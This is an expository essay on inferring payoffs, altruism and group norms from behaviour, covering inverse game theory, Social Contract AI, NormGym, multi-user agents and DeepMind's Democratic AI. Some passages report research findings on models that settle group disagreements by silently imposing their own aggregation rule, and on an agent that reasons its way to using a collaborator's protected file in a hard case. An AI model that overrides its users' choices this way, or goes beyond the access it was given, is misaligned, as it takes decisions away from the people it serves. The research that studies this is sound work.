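$$0.89\,(A - B) - 0.11\,(D - C) \approx 2.53$$

$$0.78\,(A - B) - 0.22\,(D - C) \approx 2.09$$

In the solution, *A* − *B* is about 3 and *D* − *C* is about 1. This rules out "stag always best" and "one hare at most", but not "hare pays 10", where the differences are also 3 and 1.

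The observer could solve for both differences only because the hunters faced partners who behaved differently. If they had been equally consistent and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would have been the same.

Freihaut and Ramponi use noisy equilibria partly because they take them to be unique, but the stag hunt has a unique noisy equilibrium only if there is enough noise. If both hunters had a *b* of 5, the original payoffs would support one equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which each hunts stag less than 1% of the time. Even an observer who knew the payoffs perfectly couldn't predict which of these the hunters would settle into.

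### The part of a payoff that play leaves out

The "hare pays 10" game is the original game, except that each hunter gets 9 more whenever the other hunts hare. This bonus depends only on the partner's action, so it never affects a hunter's own choice. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call this the nonstrategic component of a game. They prove that it greatly affects how good the equilibria are without changing where they are. By changing only this component, they can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

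With one user, the corresponding ambiguity is a constant added to every option, which doesn't affect which option is best, but in a group the missing part can. Both hunting stag gives the hunters a total payoff of 6 in either game, while both hunting hare gives a total of 2 in the original and 20 in the other. Many of the effects people have on each other don't show in their choices. How much a flatmate's late-night music bothers the others may not affect when they play their own. A system that sets the house rules needs to know how much it bothers them, but it could watch them choose when to play their own music for years without finding out.

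People do reveal such feelings when their actions affect what others do later, for instance by moving out. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out what an observer would need in games that unfold over time, with firms deciding whether to enter a market as their main example. The observer must know how the players' choices respond to payoffs and how much they discount the future. If nothing else restricts the payoffs, the observer must also see at least two settings that differ in how today's actions change tomorrow's situation, and enough different patterns of behaviour by the rivals. With *M* possible situations and *B* combinations of rival actions, the number of patterns needed is

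$$\frac{MB - 1}{M - 1}$$

rounded up. With two situations and two rival actions, that makes three. The observer can then recover a player's payoffs up to a single constant. This is enough for a rule that adds up gains, if the gains are comparable, but a rule that favours whoever is worst off also needs the constant.

Three patterns are enough in principle, even if they are nearly identical, such as a rival who enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502. But Liu and Lin show that if the patterns are ten times closer together, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, or 10,000 times as much where a payoff depends on two rivals jointly. In their example of American Airlines and Southwest, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 cases (each one route in one quarter), so they could rarely observe how American behaved without it. Even the most precise estimate of how Southwest's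 presence affected American's payoffs had a margin of uncertainty almost six times as wide as the range of behaviour in the data. The same problem arises with flatmates who have lived together for years, because each always faces much the same behaviour from the others.

### Estimating how careful people are

Like the stag hunt calculation, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the values of *b* are known. It covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 payoffs to find, but the frequencies of play provide only 18 equations. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the weights have a unique solution exactly when there are as many independent equations as features. Otherwise, their method returns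 a set of weights that fit.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) drop the assumption that the observer knows how noisy the players are. The observer then again can't tell low stakes from carelessness, so they assume the overall size of the feature weights and estimate the noise and the weights together. In simulations with 10,000 rounds of play and weights of total size 1, their method's average error was 0.12. The older method's error was 0.14 when given the correct noise level, 0.50 when given half that level and 1.04 when given double.

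These larger errors are mostly errors of scale, where the estimated weights are half or twice their true size. Virk and colleagues also found that a wrong guess about the overall size did little harm to the estimates of which features mattered more to the players. Those estimates may be enough to predict play. A designer who wants to add up different people's rewards also needs the scale, as with Ann and Ben. This difficulty doesn't show up in zero-sum games because the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so the group has nothing to maximise.

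### How much play an observer needs

If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no amount of data may be enough to learn which payoffs are possible. Suppose a hunter has gone for stag in every one of 10,000 rounds. If the hunter would never choose hare, hare could be much worse than stag. If the hunter would choose hare once in a million rounds, the two must be equally good, because players in an exact equilibrium never choose a worse option. These cases allow very different payoffs, but the observer can't tell them apart from the 10,000 rounds. Barbara and colleagues prove that this makes the set of possible payoffs impossible to learn in general.

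The problem becomes manageable if the observer allows for players falling slightly short of their best response. For two players, Barbara and colleagues show that, in the worst case, halving this allowance doubles the number of rounds needed, and halving the acceptable error in the payoffs quadruples it. In Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantees for larger groups, the amount of data needed grows with the number of combinations of actions. If each person has five possible actions, two people have 25 combinations and ten people have almost 10 million.

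Computing time is another obstacle. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium, and Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, note that noisy equilibria are just as hard to compute. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, found a way to avoid the search when the observer already has the equilibrium strategies. Their algorithm has two parts that work against each other. One adjusts the payoffs to make the players' behaviour look sensible, while the other looks for a player who could have done better. For a large class of games, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The observer must know the form of the payoffs, apart from some parameters, and be able to calculate or simulate them. A version for incomplete observations predicted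 Spanish electricity prices better than a standard statistical forecasting method. Good forecasts don't establish that the payoffs are right, though, since the hunters' play would look the same whether two hares gave them 1 each or 10 each.

### Do people play equilibria?

All these methods depend on the players being in or near some equilibrium. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested how well this describes people. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 online participants in 2,416 different two-player, two-action games. They scored theories on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same data gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model of people who think only one step ahead, choose noisily and dislike risk scored 82%.

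The score rose to 97% when Zhu and colleagues let the noise, the depth of reasoning and people's beliefs about others' noise vary from game to game. In more complicated games, people's choices followed the payoffs less closely. An observer who used the same *b* for every game would therefore mistake the difficulty of a game for indifference to its payoffs. The participants got no feedback between games, so these were first attempts. People who deal with each other every day may come closer to an equilibrium.

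Assuming the wrong model of reasoning can badly distort the inferred payoffs. Suppose the hunters in the original game have a *b* of 1 and think only one step ahead, each treating the other's choice as a coin toss. The average advantage of stag is then half of 3 minus half of 1, which is 1, and each hunts stag 73% of the time. An observer who assumed a noisy equilibrium and already knew that *A* − *B* was 3 would conclude that *D* − *C* was 4.4 instead of 1.

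Aguirre Salazar and colleagues try two alternatives. In the first, a correlated equilibrium, players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, that nobody gains by disobeying. In the second, players respond noisily to each other's latest move, which always leads to a single long-run pattern of play, even in the stag hunt. Tests on artificial games and simulated road junctions showed trade-offs between the models, and neither was clearly better. An observer who assumes the wrong model could easily mistake a driver's obedience to a signal for courtesy.

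### Self-interest and concern for others

Even a perfect estimate of what players are trying to achieve mixes two things that a designer may want to keep apart. A cook who keeps putting onions next to the pot might like having them there, or might want to help a colleague who enjoys cooking. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model the reward that guides person *i*'s behaviour in a group of *n* people as

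$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here *r* is a person's own interest, which the paper calls the intrinsic reward, and λ is their level of altruism. When λ is 0, the person ignores everyone else's interests. At 1, they care as much about the others' average interest as about their own, and at −1 they want to harm the others as much as benefit themselves. The model assumes that the players know each other's interests and that each person's altruism is the same whoever they are with.

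If the cook always works with the same colleague, liking the onions there and wanting to help can lead to the same behaviour. Even if the observer knew how altruistic everyone was, each person's own interests would still be ambiguous. For example, the observer could add a reward for entering a situation and subtract it when the person leaves, adjusted for discounting, without changing what anyone does.

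Changing the colleague helps separate the two explanations. If the cook works with someone who cares only about delivering meals, and still puts the onions by the pot, the cook probably likes them there. If the cook starts setting out plates instead, altruism is more likely. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this works in general if there is one more person than a group can hold and the observer sees each person in two different groups. For three cooks who work in pairs, observing all three possible pairs is enough. The observer can then determine each person's altruism exactly and their own interests up to a constant, as long as changing partners sufficiently affects how the situation develops.

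Suppose the observer's estimate of the cook's altruism is wrong but still predicts the cook's behaviour. Some other error must then be making up for it. This can't be a wrong estimate of the cook's own interests, because that estimate would have to be wrong by different amounts with different colleagues. It can't be a wrong scaling of the colleagues' interests either, because the observer would then mispredict how the colleagues behave. The only other possibility is an error in the value that the cook places on future situations. But if the observer sees the cook in two sufficiently different groups, that value can be wrong only by an added constant, which can't make up for the error in altruism.

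The proof assumes that everyone plays a noisy equilibrium with the same known *b*. As before, a shared *b* makes an erratic person's interests look weaker than they are, so the observer would overestimate the altruism of anyone who helps that person. The assumption that each person's altruism stays the same between groups is just as important, and someone who is generous to friends and cold to strangers would violate it.

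### Random games and a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on simulated players. Their preferred method estimates how each player behaves, then looks for rewards under which that behaviour would be close to a noisy best response. A more direct method assumes an exact noisy equilibrium and computes it for each candidate set of rewards. In randomly generated three-player games with 512 situations and five actions, they compared data from all four groups of three that can be formed from four players with the same amount of data from one group. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

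| Error in estimated altruism | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |

The preferred method's error was about 15 times as large with one group as with four. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, so the ambiguity in the theory doesn't always prevent a good estimate. But it had an advantage because the simulated players were in the kind of equilibrium it assumed. It did less well in four-player games, where it got worse with more data. Two existing methods, which learned from one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, the latter much worse than guessing.

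The second test used a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where three simulated chefs worked two at a time. One chef's own reward came from delivering meals, another's from cooking and the third's from both. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly hostile, and they could block each other from the pot. After learning from the chefs, the system replaced one member of a pair and tried to act with a chosen level of altruism towards the other. Villin and Dimitrakakis measured how far the remaining chef's results differed from its results with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards.

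This error was 0.025 with data from all three pairs and 0.330 with data from one pair. One of the older methods had an error of 0.450. When the designers raised the intended altruism of a machine built with that older method, the chef it worked with did no better and sometimes did worse. A machine that mistakes a chef's hostility for part of what someone enjoys can do harm when it tries to help. The method that separated hostility from enjoyment produced a helpful machine, even though the chefs it learned from were never helpful. Neither test involved humans, so it is unknown whether real people's altruism is steady enough for the method to work.

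### Counting a person twice

The same confusion can change what a group gets when a system adds up the inferred rewards. Suppose two people have to share one of two options, X and Y. Person 1 cares as much about person 2's interest as about their own, while person 2 is selfish.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1's own interest | 3 | 1 |
| Person 2's own interest | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sum of own interests | 4 | 3.5 |
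| Person 1's inferred reward | 4 | 3.5 |
| Person 2's inferred reward | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sum of inferred rewards | 5 | 6 |

X has the higher total if the system adds up each person's own interests, but Y does if it adds up the rewards that explain their behaviour, because those rewards count person 2's interest twice, once through person 2 and once through person 1's concern for person 2. This happens whenever person 1's altruism level is above one third. Person 1 would still choose X, even after taking person 2's interest fully into account.

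In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, adding up the inferred rewards gives each person's own interest a weight of 1 plus the average altruism of everyone else. If all are equally altruistic, the weights are equal and the options rank as they would in an unweighted sum, unless people are so hostile that the weights fall to zero or below. If altruism differs, the most altruistic person gets the lowest weight, because their altruism raises everyone's weight but their own. Hostility from others lowers a person's weight, so someone surrounded by people with an altruism level of −0.25 would have their interests count for a quarter less.

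A designer could defend the larger sum by arguing that person 1's concern for person 2 is a real preference and deserves as much respect as any other. But the same argument would also count the hostile chefs' wish to see a colleague fail, which is harder to defend. Adding up only people's own interests avoids both effects, but the designer must first separate those interests from altruism. A system that served only person 1 could skip that step, because it would be right to act on everything person 1 wants, including what they want for person 2.

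## An assistant that learns a group's norm from the ultimatum game

Villin and Dimitrakakis tried to infer what each chef wanted. A system that serves a group could instead look for a norm, a standard of behaviour that the members share and expect of each other. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) tried this with a language-model assistant that watches a group divide things up and then has to divide them the same way. Their study is an early proof of concept in which GPT-4 played all the people.

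In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as $10 with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything. A selfish proposer offers little or nothing, a fair one offers half, and an altruistic one offers most or all of it.

Fränken and colleagues contrast their method with Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles, such as not being hateful, and train a model to follow them. These principles can reflect the developers' own preferences, and it is hard to predict how well they will work for unfamiliar requests. The assistant in *Social Contract AI* has only one fixed principle, to find out the group's norms and match them.

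### Rewriting the policy after each round

Each simulated user was a separate copy of GPT-4 with a short policy, such as "be selfish when making offers". The assistant started with a random policy. After each round of games, another language model read the transcripts, compared the assistant's behaviour with the users' and wrote the assistant a new policy. The assistant couldn't see the earlier games, so its only information about the group in the next round was this policy of a sentence or two.

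The rewriting model had to produce a short, general policy that would make the assistant behave exactly like the users, without mentioning offers or currencies. Its prompt included a warning that the users' principles might not be the most just ones. One advantage of this method is that the inferred norm is in plain words, so members of a real group could read it and object. That would be much harder with a list of reward weights.

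Fränken and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each setting, with five rounds of revision. In the main results, users played each other eight times and the assistant played users twice, once in each role. The users' policies never changed. The researchers also set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so users with the same policy behaved alike and were much more consistent than real people.

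When all the users shared a policy, either selfish (offering 0%) or altruistic (offering 100%), the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single revision. The assistant learned more slowly when the users' manners didn't fit their offers. When altruistic users insulted the responder while giving everything away, the assistant's offers moved towards theirs but still fell short after five rounds. Selfish users who flattered the responder caused a similar delay.

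### From dollars to medicine

An assistant that had learned a selfish norm from games with dollars kept making selfish offers of dollars. But when it divided grams of medicine, an altruistic default that the researchers had arbitrarily given it strongly influenced its offers. In a separate run in which they asked it to explain itself, the assistant offered the responder 22 of 33 litres of baby formula and cited the well-being of infants.

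Fränken and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise, since only the currency had changed. A human observer might have hesitated too, because many people would keep most of a cash windfall but share medicine, and games with dollars don't show whether these users are among them. The bigger problem is that the assistant fell back on the researchers' default, the same weakness they had found in written constitutions. An assistant with a single user could ask that person how to divide medicine, but one that asked a group would still have to decide what to do when the answers differed.

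### A group that is four-fifths selfish

In one such disagreement, 80% of the users were selfish and 20% were altruistic. The assistant ended up with a selfish policy in about 80% of the runs and an altruistic one in about 20%. The shares of runs also roughly matched the shares of users in groups that were 50% or 20% selfish. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a probability, but they are enough to rule out simple majority rule, which would have made the assistant selfish in every run with the 80% selfish group.

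Suppose the group has ten users, and each dislikes an offer in proportion to how far it is from the offer they would make. The table gives these distances in percentage points. The distances for copying are averages across runs.

| | Assistant's offer | Distance for each of 8 selfish users | Distance for each of 2 altruistic users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 20% | 20 | 80 | 320 |
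| Majority rule | 0% | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Copying the distribution | 0% in 80% of runs, 100% in 20% | 20 | 80 | 320 |

Copying has the same average distances as averaging, but a real group would get one assistant, not the average of 20 runs. That assistant would either offer nothing or give everything away. In a fifth of cases, eight people would get an assistant that follows the norm of the other two. The match between the two distributions therefore shows that the assistant is sensitive to the group's make-up, but it doesn't resolve the conflict within any one group.

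Choosing a policy this way is much like letting one randomly chosen user decide, which resists manipulation and gives minorities some influence. A group might choose such a lottery for those reasons, but nobody chose it here. GPT-4's temperature was zero, so the differences between runs probably came from details such as the randomly chosen currencies and amounts.

Fränken and colleagues suggest prompting the assistant to learn several policies in one run. The assistant could then learn that the group is divided 80 to 20, but it would still have to decide what to offer.

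### Norms people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms people could agree on, instead of maximizing a weighted sum of utilities like Harsanyi's, for several reasons. They doubt that people will ever accept a single scale for ranking all outcomes, and think people could more easily agree on principles for particular uses of AI. Self-interested companies and governments also have little reason to build a machine that serves everyone impartially, but they may accept rules that leave each of them better off. Finally, a system can learn a limited set of rules more easily than everyone's preferences about everything.

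They also argue that the preferences a developer collects may be the wrong thing to add up. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would favour building it, but a fair agreement might let the copyright holders veto it.

One objection is that people may not agree on norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own system. Where it could seriously harm others, they hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. This leaves the hardest conflicts to politics, but combining people's preferences in a weighted sum also requires someone to choose the weights.

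Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that when actual negotiation would take too long, a system could follow the norms people would have agreed on. One way they propose to estimate these norms is to multiply together what each person would gain compared with having no deal, and find the arrangement with the highest product. In a $10 ultimatum game where money measures how much people benefit, the possible splits compare as follows.

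| Offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | $0 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | $8 | $2 | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | $5 | $5 | 10 | 25 |
| 100% | $0 | $10 | 10 | 0 |

The two shares have the same sum however the money is split, but their product is largest when they are equal. Even a group of selfish users might agree to split equally. If each of them is the proposer half the time, they average $5 a game whether proposers keep everything or always share equally, but equal sharing gives them $5 every time. Those who dislike risk would prefer a rule of equal sharing even though they offer nothing when they propose, so an assistant that only watched them play would learn to offer nothing.

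Observed play also reflects bargaining power. An offer of $4 might come from generosity, a norm of fairness, or fear that the responder would reject anything less. Responders who accept $1 because they are desperate for money may not think the split is fair.

Hypothetical agreements can have the same flaw. Suppose the proposer has a rival offer and would get $6 without a deal, while the responder would get nothing. If the proposer keeps *x* dollars, the product is

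$$(x - 6)(10 - x)$$

which is highest when *x* is 8. The responder's share drops from $5 to $2 only because the proposer has a better alternative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people should start from a fair bargaining position, and that a system's standards should be ones it can justify to everyone affected. A record of who offered what can't establish whether either condition holds. They also note that many existing norms are oppressive and shape what people come to want, so a system that learned its norms purely by observation would learn those too.

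Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can reason about agreements when prompted. In one hard case, an AI agent needs a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it can't reach. Models that simulated a negotiation between the people affected got almost all 240 cases right, while models that relied on rules did badly on the hard ones. But the researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and they designed the hard cases so that breaking a rule would benefit everyone. The experiment shows that models can follow this reasoning, but real people might not agree to what the models predict they would.

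### Telling a norm from a habit

Even a system built only to learn a group's existing norms has to distinguish them from tastes and habits. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) treats norms and desires as two possible causes of the same action, which an observer can weigh against each other. Suppose six colleagues in turn leave the last slice of cake. If there is no norm against taking it and each of them has an even chance of not wanting it, all six would leave it 1 time in 64. If there is a norm that everyone follows, all six are certain to leave it. An observer who initially thought a norm was 10% likely should now think it about 88% likely.

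This calculation assumes that the colleagues' tastes are independent. If the cake is stale, all six would leave it anyway, and the observer would learn nothing about norms. Seeing someone take the slice and get disapproving looks would be more informative. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, point out that punishment and approval both give people a reason to follow a norm and provide evidence that it exists. In the ultimatum game, a responder can punish a proposer by rejecting the offer. Fränken and colleagues recorded rejections but left the analysis for later work, so their results cover only offers.

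*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can separate norms from habits. A newcomer, run by a small model, had to answer difficult exam questions and could get help from two other AI agents. These agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji. Otherwise, they wrote "No response." The newcomer largely failed to learn the norms from a memory of past discussions. It did better when a separate component edited its messages to fit the norm. Average success rates were 68.5% when that component used Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano.

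Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular made-up word. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits. When messages were limited to 200 words and the habits included opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Psychologists have found that children also copy pointless actions, but less when copying has a downside.

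### NormGym

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *NormGym* that larger models are better at learning a group's norm. Their benchmark puts a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café, with five to nine other agents and a hidden, arbitrary norm. There are 50 norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to complete tasks without breaking the norm.

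| | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human performance | 88.0% |

The human figure uses the best human result for each of 25 norms, so a typical person would probably score lower. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. If a group can state its norms, telling the system is far more reliable than having it learn them by watching.

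Li and colleagues found that the models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule in 173 moves without punishment, but dropped the rule only after receiving a red X itself. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. A system that has to offend people to learn their norms would be poorly suited to a care home, one of the settings Li and colleagues have in mind.

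In a further test, the researchers used eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored perfectly on six of the eight norms. This result is more encouraging than those in *Reading the Room*, but the test covered only norms the model already found easy.

NormGym doesn't test whether a norm deserves to be followed. Some of its norms reserve doors or seats for a particular social group, identified by shirt colour. A model with a perfect score would comply with segregated seating as readily as with a zigzag queue. The red X shows what the community punishes, but not whether the people kept out of the good seats agreed to the rule.

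### Several users, one assistant

Language models also make mistakes with groups whose members state their wishes openly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on office tasks with simulated users. In one task, the models had to carry out requests from users with different levels of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%.

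Arranging meetings was harder. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. Yang and colleagues then reran the task on four other models, using the same calendars but a single organiser who knew them all and spoke for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of several people, even before the models had to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

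Yang and colleagues gave the models rules for resolving conflicts, such as following whoever has more authority, so their tests don't cover how to combine preferences. But one result suggests that habits from outside the group can affect how a model applies the group's rules. When they gave junior staff the highest authority and told the models to ignore job titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, though the other three models in that test were unaffected.

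Without a rule for combining a group's preferences, models tend to supply their own. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave models groups whose preferences supported different joint choices under different aggregation rules. The models usually recommended a single option without mentioning that they had chosen a rule. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result of such confidence an "artificial consensus", because the group's preferences don't determine an answer. The assistant in *Social Contract AI* did something similar when it gave a divided group one policy. But in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, when the models were told in the instructions that users kept the right to decide how to combine their preferences, they overwhelmingly handed the choice back to the users.

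## A redistribution rule learned from an investment game

A group can choose between rules by trying them out and voting. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind describe training a system to win such votes. The system had to find a rule for sharing out the proceeds of a joint investment. Its designers rewarded it for finding a rule that won more votes than a rival, without specifying what a fair share would be.

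### One round under three rules

Four people play online for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins, privately decides how many to put into a public fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it back to the players under a redistribution rule. One player, chosen at random, receives 10 coins every round. The other three all receive the same endowment, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins and stays fixed for the whole game.

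Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with three others. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player contributed. If player *i* contributes *c* out of an endowment of *e*, *C* is the sum of all contributions and *P* is the sum of all four fractions, the liberal egalitarian payout is

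$$y_i = 1.6\,C \times \frac{c_i / e_i}{P}$$

Suppose Nora has 10 coins, and Omar, Pia and Sam have 4 each. Nora contributes 5, Omar 4, Pia 2 and Sam nothing. The contributions total 11, so the fund pays out 17.6 coins.

| | Nora | Omar | Pia | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contribution | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraction contributed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strict egalitarian payout | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
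| Libertarian payout | 8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian payout | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, Sam ends the round with 8.4 coins and Omar, who gave everything, with 4.4. Each contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to its contributor, so each player earns most by giving nothing, although all four would gain if everyone gave. According to *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), people contribute about half their money on average when they play the game once, but contributions fall towards zero over repeated rounds.

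The libertarian rule removes this problem, since a contributed coin always returns 1.6 coins to its owner, but it preserves Nora's head start. The liberal egalitarian rule treats a contribution of 5 of her 10 coins the same as 2 of Pia's 4, which weakens Nora's reason to contribute. If all four players gave everything under this rule, each would receive 8.8 coins. The three poorer players would more than double their money, but Nora would end up with less than the 10 coins she could have kept.

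The 756 people in a first experiment behaved much as these incentives suggest. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat. A rule could therefore be unpopular because it let people free-ride, left them very unequal, or took so much from the richest player that the fund shrank.

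### How play and votes train the rule

Koster and colleagues first collected pilot data from about 4,000 participants playing under a variety of rules, then trained neural networks to imitate individual players. Each network used everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts in the game so far to predict how many coins its player would contribute next. Imitation only requires predicting what a player will contribute, whereas inferring rewards from play requires explaining why, usually by assuming an equilibrium.

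The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment. Koster and colleagues therefore divided each player's total payout over the ten rounds by the player's endowment. They used this ratio as the utility in the logistic formula for noisy choice, with a consistency of 1.4. An extra 4 coins from one of the rules would raise Omar's chance of voting for it from 50% to 80%, but Nora would need an extra 10. A coin thus sways a poorer player's vote more than a richer one's. The researchers based this weighting on how people had voted in the pilot games, not on a judgment about fairness.

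Next they trained another neural network to act as the referee who divides the fund. It calculated each player's share from only the current round's endowments and contributions. They rewarded it for the number of votes it could expect from the simulated players against a rival rule. To find a strong rival, Koster and colleagues had the simulated players vote on many mixtures of the three rules, and the pure liberal egalitarian rule won. Training then took 10,000 steps of 1,024 simulated games each, about ten million in total, which is far more than the researchers could have paid people to play.

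Finally, they tested the learned rule on new people, used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

This method uses people's play to model what they will do under a given rule, and their votes to set the objective. The separation matters because how someone acts under a rule can be a poor guide to what they think of it. Sam may contribute nothing when the fund is divided equally and still vote for a rule that stops everyone from contributing nothing. Similarly, two hunters can be stuck hunting hare when both would be better off hunting stag together.

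In the tests, people first played ten practice rounds with equal sharing. They then played ten rounds under each of two rules, in varying order, and voted for one. Nobody explained the rules to them, so they had to judge by experience. After the vote, they played four more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of being used in those rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so each vote raised a rule's chances by 25 percentage points whatever the others did, and nobody had a reason to vote dishonestly. Because the votes affected which rule people then played under, they were more like choices with stakes than survey answers, though Koster and colleagues call them "stated preferences" in a summary for DeepMind's website.

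### The votes

The learned rule won a majority against every rival.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | | 62.4% |

The preprint gave 63.3% for the contest with human referees, which the published version changed to 62.4%. The total of 1,744 appears in both versions but is probably a mistake, because the preprint's counts for the five sets of endowments add up to 1,768, which also fits the total number of participants. With 1,768 as the total, the learned rule's share against the liberal egalitarian rule would be 53.8%.

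Koster and colleagues give those separate counts in the preprint's supplement. The counts also show where the learned rule beat its strongest rival. The last column gives the shares that the simulated players predicted.

| Endowments | People's votes for the learned rule | Simulated votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
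| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The published paper combines the two most unequal conditions, where the learned rule got 47.4% of the votes, and reports no reliable difference. Its statistical test could detect only a preference for the learned rule, not one for its rival. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the learned rule lost by 162 votes to 210. If all the votes were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 80. But the members of a group shared the same games and tended to vote alike, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

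Across the four unequal conditions, the learned rule won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%). Nearly all of its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule therefore came from games in which everyone had the same endowment, where the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains that the learned rule overpaid generous contributors in these games, presumably because this taught newcomers faster that contributing pays. People who already knew the game might need this lesson less.

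### Why the learned rule was popular

When endowments were unequal, the learned rule broadly followed the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment. For example, a player who gives 1 coin out of 4 gets a share based on that quarter under the liberal egalitarian rule, but loses nearly all of that share under the learned rule.

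This combination balanced the group's total earnings and equality well, while the simple rules each gave up too much of one or the other. Koster and colleagues also asked players seven questions after the vote, such as which referee was fairer and which would lead to everyone doing better. The best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they said would make them personally better off. Votes were mostly self-interested, though players' views on fairness and cooperation also helped predict them.

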